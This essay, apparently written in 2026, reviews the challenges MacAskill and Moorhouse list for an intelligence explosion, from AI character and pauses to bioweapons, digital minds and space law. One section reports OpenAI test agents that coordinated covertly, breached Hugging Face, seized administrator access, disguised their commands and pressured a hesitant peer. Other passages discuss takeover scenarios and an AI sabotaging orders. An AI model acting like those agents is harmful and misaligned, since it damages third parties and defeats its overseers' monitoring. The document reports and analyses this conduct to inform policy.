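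### AI character and deals with AI

Some work helps with both takeover and other challenges, which makes it harder to rank one above the other. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that companies should think much harder about how honest, obedient or cooperative their AI systems are. They give the example of the 1991 Soviet coup, which collapsed after special forces refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. If AI systems do such jobs in future, their character will determine whether they refuse.

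In one of MacAskill and Davidson's scenarios, a general asks an AI to build a regiment that is loyal only to him and capable of breaking the law. The AI obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating AI systems that break it, so it does as he asks. A differently trained AI would refuse and report him. They also describe the opposite danger, in which a conscientious AI decides that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president then replaces that AI with a model that follows any order.

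The main counterargument is that companies and users will decide how AI behaves, whatever researchers recommend. Customers will buy the most helpful model, and a determined user will find a way around its restrictions. MacAskill and Davidson's best reply is that markets put little pressure on how AI behaves in rare situations. No company loses customers because of what its model would do in a constitutional crisis, so companies can choose that behaviour carefully at almost no cost.

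Someone who puts alignment first could answer that choosing a character is pointless until developers can reliably give it to an AI. MacAskill and Davidson reply that some characters may be easier to instil than others, or may keep people safe even if training only partly succeeds. Their evidence is thin, because they rely on reports from alignment researchers that good character training has helped models behave better in new situations.

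In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill told Robert Wiblin that people could also lower the risk of takeover by paying AI systems. He values the world economy at roughly a quadrillion dollars, so a misaligned AI with an even chance of seizing it would want at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt, if it valued every dollar equally. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AI to prefer a modest guaranteed sum to that gamble.

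A mildly cautious AI, such as one that valued money by its square root, would still want $250 trillion. The deal becomes cheap only if a small amount, such as ten million dollars, is worth almost as much to the AI as the world. The AI would also need to believe the offer, even though it cannot sue and may suspect a test. Contract rights for AI systems would help, so research on digital minds could also reduce the chance of takeover.

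### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and agents struggling with those tasks caused most of the trouble.

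The agents found one another through a shared store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own commands on its servers and took passwords and some private data. Agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

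The agents already knew how to work out the flags. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flags as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents experimented with disguising their actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another.

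One agent recognised that it should not harm real systems, and paused. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. The operation could then disable monitoring and bring in newer models, until it controlled a company that governments had come to depend on.

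Her "50 percent" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and set them tasks that required breaking into software. Its training had also rewarded earlier agents for elaborate cheating. Paying such agents, as MacAskill suggests, would not obviously have helped, because they were pursuing scores. Giving them credit for honestly reporting that a task was impossible might have done more.

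METR's evidence is also limited. Its report covers about a week of activity, and the investigators relied on AI tools to read most of the transcripts, though they say these tools are often unreliable.

OpenAI's response gives the alignment-first view stronger support. A team at the company noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Engineers rebuilt the package store, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. Agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. This weakens the hope that catching an AI once will stop the next attempt.

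The incident should raise most people's estimate of the chance of takeover. Someone who moved from 10 to 30 percent would consider work on preventing takeover three times as important and other work only about a fifth less important. A human plotter could also use hundreds of agents that can divide up an attack on a company. Someone who could post on such a board might be able to direct them, because OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents.

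Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to her. Some think the problem is fixable, and others say companies should stop training new models. The sources know the models better than outside critics do, but they are anonymous, and the report doesn't show what share of employees agree with them.

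One option under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this does not make a model safe, and the OpenAI agents did all their damage through internal tests. This policy would also give a few executives abilities that no government or competitor had. A company that thought only about takeover might choose it without noticing that it worsened another problem on the list.

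### The case for a pause

Colbourn complained that MacAskill and Moorhouse never mention a pause. They do suggest ways to slow the intelligence explosion, such as compulsory testing before release, but they also suggest starting it earlier, so that software has less room for sudden improvement later. Colbourn called this reckless, because nobody knows how close AI is to sustaining its own improvement. His objection is reasonable, since an earlier start would also leave alignment researchers less time. Moorhouse agreed that starting earlier would be reckless if it made a software explosion more likely, and conceded that they should perhaps have put more emphasis on pausing.

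Moorhouse and Colbourn also seemed to disagree about whether a pause was feasible, and events since then have somewhat favoured Colbourn's view. In October 2025, an open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help create the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

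Support for being able to slow down is still far from an agreement to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can stop alone without losing ground to the others. All of them might still prefer a joint pause.

Proposed delays also differ in length. In January 2026 MacAskill suggested that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause, beginning when a panel of experts decides that an intelligence explosion is about to start. Governments would use the month to draft treaties on AI, new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital beings. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. A month might be enough to sign agreements that diplomats had already prepared, but would be of little use to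 someone who thinks alignment may be impossible.

Some people prefer a slowdown to a pause because alignment researchers may need more advanced AI to make further progress. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replied that theoretical work on alignment has received almost no effort, and that if this work failed, developers could end the pause and proceed slowly. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that governments could lift a pause gradually without restarting the AI race.

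Dai, who favours a long pause, gave an example that connects it to the rest of the list. Suppose the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If a good future requires solving four such problems, and they are independent, the chance of success is that number to the fourth power.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
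| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the list matters even to someone who wants to stop AI development. The second decade of a pause adds about 12 percentage points to the chance of a good future if alignment is the only problem, and 27 if there are four problems. The larger gain depends on people working on all four. If they worked only on alignment and the other three stayed at 50 percent each, even solving alignment completely would raise the chance of a good future only from about 6 percent to 12.5 percent.

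## Which items on the lists are better grounded

There is much more evidence for some entries on the lists than for others, although the four problems in Dai's example are presented as equally real. Four questions help to identify the better-grounded entries. Has anyone demonstrated the mechanism, or is there a present case? Would the item matter without explosive growth? Do specialists outside AI futurism take it seriously? Can anyone act on it now?

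How well grounded an item is depends on how strongly it is stated. Concentrated power, for example, can mean a government using AI to find its critics, which already happens, or a company using an intelligence explosion to dominate the world permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* often puts a modest version and a strong version under one heading, so a critic who rejects the strong version may not disagree with a supporter who defends the modest one.

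### Concentration of power and surveillance

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a data system that picks out residents for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's phone app in 2019 and found that using too much electricity could be enough to attract attention. The economist Martin Beraja and his colleagues reported in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and that the purchases made later protests less likely.

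Democracies have a milder form of the problem. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that the US government generally needs a warrant to collect private data about citizens directly, but can often acquire data in other ways. For example, agencies can buy phone-location records from data brokers. They used to have too few staff to examine most of what they could buy, and AI removes that limit.

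No ruler has yet replaced his army with machines, but the history of coups suggests why one might want to. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. A ruler with an obedient mechanical army would have much less to fear from his own officers. He would still depend on the people who maintained the machines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an insider with a hidden way into the software could take over the army.

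Narayanan and Kapoor doubt most predictions about superintelligence, but they accept that AI can concentrate power. They object to some of the remedies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that a government trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands would have to license models and restrict those that anyone can download. It would have to add restrictions as AI improved, and would end up with permanently greater power over what people may build and publish. A policy against misuse could therefore concentrate power further.

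Narayanan and Kapoor also say that rivals can match the best models within months, which counts against permanent domination by one company or country. How much such a lead matters depends on the rate of growth. In an economy growing 3 percent a year, a three-month lead amounts to less than 1 percent of output. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, a country three months ahead would have more than twice its rival's. A small technical lead could therefore bring world domination only with explosive growth, which surveillance of dissidents does not require.

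*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the US government should need approval from Congress before using AI in certain high-risk ways. This requirement would help even if AI stopped improving today. Congress cannot write rules in advance for every design choice in such systems, but without this requirement it would have to trust the executive branch to govern its own use of AI.

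### Persuasion and public debate

Researchers have measured AI persuasion in large experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These gains are relative, so if a conversation normally moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 percent gain would raise that to about 12.

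Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models both mattered less. The more effective methods worked by getting models to present more information, but they also made that information less accurate. Hackenburg and his colleagues found this by checking 466,769 factual claims. This kind of persuasion is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse's army of skilled lawyers than to the popular fear of messages designed around each voter's weaknesses. Rules covering only the largest models would therefore miss a smaller one that a political campaign had trained to persuade.

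People do not always act on a changed opinion, so effects on behaviour matter too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI shifted attitudes by 10 percentage points or more and reports new experiments in which conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour.

All these participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign has to get people's attention first. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation are overblown because people already ignore most of the misinformation available to them, so producing more of it should change little. This argument is strong for fake articles but weaker for chatbots, because people go to chatbots with questions and read the answers.

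The strong version is AI that could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. No experiment has come close to showing this, and such an AI would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the opposite danger, that people who know how persuasive AI is will stop listening to it even when it is right. Experiments on single conversations cannot show which of these would happen over several years.

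### Biological weapons

States made biological weapons long before modern AI. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and an anthrax leak from one of its plants at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66. Small groups have found it much harder. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and apparently harmed nobody, because it had grown a vaccine strain. The dispute about AI is mainly over whether it could give such groups the skill they lack.

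In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Everyone received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off.

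Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

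Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, and AI might help a trained biologist in different ways. But it is good evidence against the claim that chatbots had already made virus-building easy for anyone by mid-2025.

AI helps much more with biology problems that people can solve on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The two studies' results are compatible if novices' main obstacle is practical skill rather than knowledge.

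AI companies take the risk seriously enough to restrict their products. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the company judged its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. He agrees but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

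Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points out that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported 16 working viruses designed with AI. This early example is less alarming than it sounds because all 16 infect bacteria.

The sceptics disagree about the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares fears of AI misuse, including new bioweapons, with the seventeenth-century fear of witches, which many experts also shared. The comparison is a poor one for biological weapons, because they have killed people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the danger and point out that their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation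 to change how it works. They recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would also work against an attacker who didn't use AI.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's strong version, an engineered disease kills nearly everyone it infects, and a single release kills most people on Earth. Animal diseases can be that lethal to those infected. The myxoma virus killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits when it first spread through Australia in 1950, but milder strains and resistant rabbits became common within a few years, and the rabbit population survived. A designer could try to prevent such a recovery, but the trials of novices provide no evidence about whether that would work.

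### Mirror life

Most of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. Immune systems and digestive enzymes rely partly on molecular shape, so they might fail to recognise or destroy a bacterium built from the opposite forms. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND (Kalra, Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), says that nobody has made such an organism but that scientists might be able to within 10 to 30 years.

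The title of *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) comes from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agrees with it. People agree less about how large the danger is. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson says that making a mirror bacterium would require "an entire parallel biochemical machinery", and that nobody knows whether the result could survive outside a laboratory. Another interviewee does not take the threat seriously at all, because no one has come close to making a mirror bacterium. That is a reason to expect a long wait, which RAND's estimate already allows for.

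Ordinary scientific progress might be enough to produce mirror bacteria, which wouldn't require a molecular printer. Biologists worry that laboratories, partly in search of new drugs, will learn to make larger and larger mirror-image molecules.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial", 2026) reports that a new White House policy bars federal funding for mirror-life research. The policy also covers many other experiments, and scientists have criticised it as a whole. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, thinks it could be both too lax and too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease.

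MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes hold back a technology without a world authority forcing them to. Human cloning has probably been possible for some time, but countries have decided against it. China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who edited the genes of twin babies. MacAskill gave these examples to explain why progress might be slower than he expects, but they also suggest that a ban on mirror life could work. It is harder to decide how much research on useful mirror-image molecules to allow.

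### Drones and nuclear arsenals

In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers at air bases far from the front. The attack supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that cheap drones can currently favour the attacker. But each drone had a human pilot, and the targets were large aircraft parked in the open.

Insect-sized drones are much less advanced. In 2025, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a flying robot that stayed in the air for 1,000 seconds, a very long time for a machine of that size, but it was powered through a wire. An attacker would have to fit a battery, sensors and a weapon into the same space.

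Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies autonomous weapons, criticised the mass-killing scenario in 2017 after activists released a film about it. He said it required governments to mass-produce tiny killer drones, defences to fail, armies to lose control of the weapons, and terrorists to organise a large attack. Scharre takes autonomous weapons seriously, and his criticism applies only to this strong version of the threat. Both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over roads and jam radio signals, which partly supports his point about defences, but both also fly drones on fibre-optic cables that nobody can jam.

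Governments can act on the modest version of the concern about autonomous weapons without deciding who is right about swarms of insect-sized drones. Diplomats have discussed possible rules for years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026.

Larger nuclear arsenals are a weaker entry. A bigger industrial base could produce more warheads, but industrial capacity has not been the main limit for decades. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, while the world economy more than doubled. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about missile defence is stronger. A country that could stop its enemy's missiles might feel free to strike first, and the enemy might attack before the defences were ready. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 for roughly this reason.

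### Rules for AI agents

Courts have already dealt with companies that blame their AI. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

That case was easy because one company ran the chatbot on its own website. It is harder to say who should pay when a customer's agent hires another company's agent, which then damages a third company's computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask how a website could check that a visitor is human, how investigators could trace an agent's actions to its user, and whether a country should have to hand over a rogue agent that has crossed its border. None of these questions depends on faster economic growth.

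Regulators got a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses the attack to show important limits in Europe's duty to report such incidents, and urges regulators to interpret the law by its purpose so that similar cases are reported. It also discusses two incidents that came to light later, involving the RubyGems software library and an Australian government health portal. European law on defective products, which will cover software from 9 December 2026, may help some victims, but it concerns harm to individuals more than damage to companies.

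In the strong version, a society gradually hands its decisions to AI agents until people no longer have much influence. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw on work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, who describe how this could happen without any hostile AI. It would require AI that can do most human work, which is a large assumption, but it would not require a century of progress in a decade.

### Digital minds

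Nobody knows whether an AI system can have experiences, so this entry does badly on the question of whether a mechanism has been demonstrated. But in 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, including neuroscientists and philosophers, used scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 possible signs of it that could count as evidence. One theory holds that a mind is conscious of information when a limited central workspace makes it available to many specialised processes. The group concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these signs.

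One method of assessing whether a computer is conscious checks it against a list of signs, and assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case a computer could have every sign on the list and feel nothing. No accepted experiment can decide between these views.

Asking an AI whether it has feelings does not help much, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe feelings it does not have. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that companies will want to sell companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, but will also have reasons to train AI to deny being sentient or to say that it enjoys serving people. A model's answer may therefore reflect its makers' commercial interests.

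In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, about one in five American adults already thought some AI systems were sentient. This alone justifies a modest version of the entry on AI sentience, since governments and companies will have to respond to people who believe that an AI can suffer, whether or not it can.

AI companies have begun to disagree about whether to study the welfare of AI systems. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models, and in 2025 it allowed some of them to end persistently abusive conversations. The same year, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called research into AI welfare "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He worries that it will encourage people to become attached to machines and campaign for their rights.

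Some lawmakers have already tried to settle whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho ruled it out in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from marrying. Legal personhood doesn't require consciousness, since companies are legal persons and don't have feelings. A legislature can sensibly refuse AI the right to own property, but declaring AI nonsentient would not establish whether it can suffer.

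Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He may have in mind defences like Air Canada's. If a chatbot were a legal person with no money, its owner could blame it and the customer would get nothing. His warning is a strong argument against letting companies use AI to avoid liability, but less clearly an argument against rules on how people treat AI.

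In the strong version, billions of digital beings work, vote and copy themselves, which would require far more than one sentient program. A critic who finds such a society absurd can still support research into whether current training methods could cause suffering.

### Value lock-in

China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. This is a modest form of value lock-in, because millions of people may get their answers from systems whose values a government has prescribed. The government could still change the requirement and have the systems retrained.

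In the strong version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, a regime lasts for an extremely long time because AI stores its values exactly and enforces them. They point out that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries. The claim about exact storage is sound, since computers can detect and correct errors in stored data. But people have fought wars over the meaning of unaltered scriptures. An AI would also have to apply old instructions to situations its designers never imagined, and two copies of it might interpret those instructions differently.

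Political history gives more support to the sceptics. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have lasted 19 years on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that those constitutions depended on people, who grow old and change their minds, and that loyal AI would do neither. But keeping AI systems loyal is the alignment problem, so permanent lock-in requires a solution that nobody has yet found.

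Some of the supporting technologies are also unproven. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention AI lie detection, which could help a government find disloyal citizens. The European Union paid for a trial of a lie detector for travellers. A journalist tried it in 2019 and answered honestly, but it classed 4 of her 16 answers as false. Technology for permanently changing people's preferences is even further off, and MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave it for later.

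Binding commitments are better grounded because they have precedents. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to order nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. States can also make an agreement permanent without new technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Diplomats who worry about lock-in could therefore start with a simple measure, such as an expiry date in any AI treaty.

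### Mining rights and data centres in orbit

Space law has a gap that could matter within a few years. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or an asteroid as territory, but it does not settle who owns material that a company digs up there. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its companies keep and sell such material, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this with fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch without owning the ocean. Opponents reply that fish reproduce and that the best sites on the Moon are few. A UN working group is due to finish its proposed principles in 2027.

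Profitable asteroid mining is much further away. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission returned about 122 grams of an asteroid in 2023 and cost more than a billion dollars, or nearly ten million dollars a gram. It was a scientific mission, so a mining company would have a lower cost per gram, but to make a profit it would have to cut that cost by an enormous factor.

Data centres in orbit may come sooner. The company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a powerful Nvidia AI chip in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator to approve up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Data centres in orbit would get nearly constant sunlight, but cooling them is difficult because heat can leave a satellite only as radiation. A radiator at about room temperature loses at most about 900 watts per square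 metre from its two faces, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators.

These projects raise ordinary legal questions about crowded orbits, collisions and jurisdiction. A satellite falls under the law of the country that registers it, so a company might register its satellites in a country with weak rules on AI.

In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue that settlements in space are much harder and less useful than enthusiasts claim. They still take the legal problem seriously, because they fear that a race for territory in space could cause conflict on Earth, and they want stronger international rules.

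The strong version is that whoever takes the Solar System's resources first will dominate everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful partly because of it. They say Earth receives about two-billionths of the Sun's output, but the correct figure is about half a billionth, which makes the resources beyond Earth look even larger. But Russia's neighbours could see what it was gaining, and its new land already had people, animals and forests to exploit. Space resources are worth little until somebody builds industry there, so this version depends heavily on an industrial explosion.

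### Settling other stars

Interstellar settlement breaks no known law of physics, but nobody has demonstrated the main steps. At its speed of about 17 kilometres a second, Voyager 1 would need about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. The probes MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would travel more than 17,000 times as fast.

The comparison of the probes' energy needs with the Sun's output is correct but easy to misread. Launching one one-kilogram probe would take about as much energy as the world uses in eight hours. Launching all ten billion would take about nine million years of energy use at the present rate, even with perfect efficiency. A vast industry in space would therefore have to be built before the plan could begin. The probes would also need a way to slow down.

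Some people outside AI futurism work on interstellar probes. In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million towards probes weighing a few grams, which lasers would push to a fifth of the speed of light. The probes were meant to fly past another star and send back pictures, and could not have stopped there or built a factory.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement to delay launches, and negotiating it is the main thing anyone could do now. The agreement would have no current activity to restrain, and it is hard to say who could enforce it.

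### Molecular printers

Atomically precise manufacturing has the weakest support of the weapons-related entries. Drexler and Smalley never settled whether its central mechanism could work. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become. It recommended experiments to find out.

Scientists can move single atoms. In 1989, IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms at a temperature close to absolute zero. But a gram of carbon contains about 50 billion trillion atoms, and a machine that placed one every second would take more than a million billion years to assemble it. A useful printer would therefore need enormous numbers of much faster machines, presumably ones that could copy themselves.

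Synthetic biology, which uses or adapts the machinery of living cells, is the modest version of molecular printing. It already works, it can be dangerous, and governments can regulate laboratories and DNA orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention it as one possible route to molecular printers, which would print almost any stable structure, but someone can take its present dangers seriously without expecting such a device.

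### The items side by side

| Item | Present case or mechanism | Need for explosive growth | Specialists outside AI futurism | Possible action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power and surveillance | Police data systems; past coups | None for surveillance, great for world domination | Widely accept it | Approval by Congress for high-risk uses |
| Epistemic disruption | Large persuasion experiments | None for measured effects | Accept the effects, dispute their scale | Tests of persuasion and accuracy |
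| Biological weapons | State programmes; AI help with computer tasks | None | Mostly accept the danger, dispute AI's contribution | Checks on DNA orders |
| Mirror life | None made | None | Mostly oppose making it, disagree about the risk | Limits on research |
| Drones | Attacks with small drones | None for attacks like Ukraine's, great for billions of drones | Accept the weapons, dispute mass killing by tiny swarms | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
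| Rules for AI agents | Air Canada; the attack on Hugging Face | None | Widely accept the need | Liability and incident reporting |
| Digital minds | No accepted test for consciousness | None for early policy, great for billions of digital workers | Deeply divided | Research on consciousness and welfare |
| Value lock-in | Political rules for chatbots | None for such rules; permanence needs reliably loyal AI | History counts against permanence | Expiry dates in treaties |
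| Off-world resources | National mining laws; test satellites | None for the law, great for domination | Accept the legal gap, doubt early profits | UN principles on mining |
| Settlement of other stars | None | Very great | Study small probes that fly past | Agreement to delay launches |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Cells; moving single atoms | Great | Mostly doubtful | Laboratory tests of the basic mechanism |

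## Whether preparing is cheap insurance

Even a poorly grounded item might deserve some preparation if preparing for it takes almost no resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument near the end of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and it is their most general reply to sceptics. They accept that an intelligence explosion may never come, but they say much of the preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed", and that anyone who waits for certainty will start too late.

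Comparing preparation to home insurance overstates the case for preparing. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and they pay when one does. Nobody has records of past intelligence explosions, and a treaty or a training course may turn out to be useless when one begins. Some preparations could also do harm. So even if preparing takes little money or effort, that alone isn't enough to justify it.

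### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, introduced the phrase "evidence dilemma" for a choice policymakers face. If they act early, their measures may turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary" (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). If they wait for stronger evidence, AI may improve too suddenly for them to respond. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that acting early could also lead to harmful policies.

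MacAskill and Moorhouse urge readers not to "succumb" to the dilemma, but they describe only the danger of waiting. That danger depends partly on how fast AI progresses, which is the point in dispute. In its discussion of losing control of AI, the 2025 report says that waiting might leave too little time, at least if progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hide their aims. A sceptic who doubts rapid progress therefore has less reason to fear waiting.

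Waiting can also improve the preparation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects waiting for conclusive evidence about severe harms, but it postpones work on some risks because safeguards are much easier to design once developers know how the relevant abilities will arise. Suppose a rule written today has a 10 percent chance of working, and one written in five years would have a 30 percent chance if it came in time. Waiting is then better unless the chance of being too late is more than two-thirds. Waiting helps much less with a treaty that needs five years of negotiation whatever anyone learns in the meantime.

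### The break-even probability

The insurance argument amounts to a simple rule. Prepare if

probability of an explosion × benefit of having prepared > cost of preparing

The benefit of preparing early is only what it adds to what people could achieve by starting later. Suppose a government can spend $100 million on training officials to use AI, and the trained officials would prevent $10 billion of losses in an explosion. The training is worth buying if the chance of an explosion is above 1 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an explosion this century is more likely than not, so they would consider the training well worth buying.

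But the training might not work, or officials might learn to trust a model that misleads them. In the table, the assumed benefit is still $10 billion, and the assumed harm from a measure that backfires is also $10 billion. That harm can occur only during an explosion in the fourth column, but whether or not an explosion comes in the last column.

| Cost | Chance it works | Chance it backfires | Break-even probability, harm only in an explosion | Break-even probability, harm in any case |
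|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| $100 million | 10% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| $10 million | 10% | 5% | 2% | 51% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| $1 billion | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

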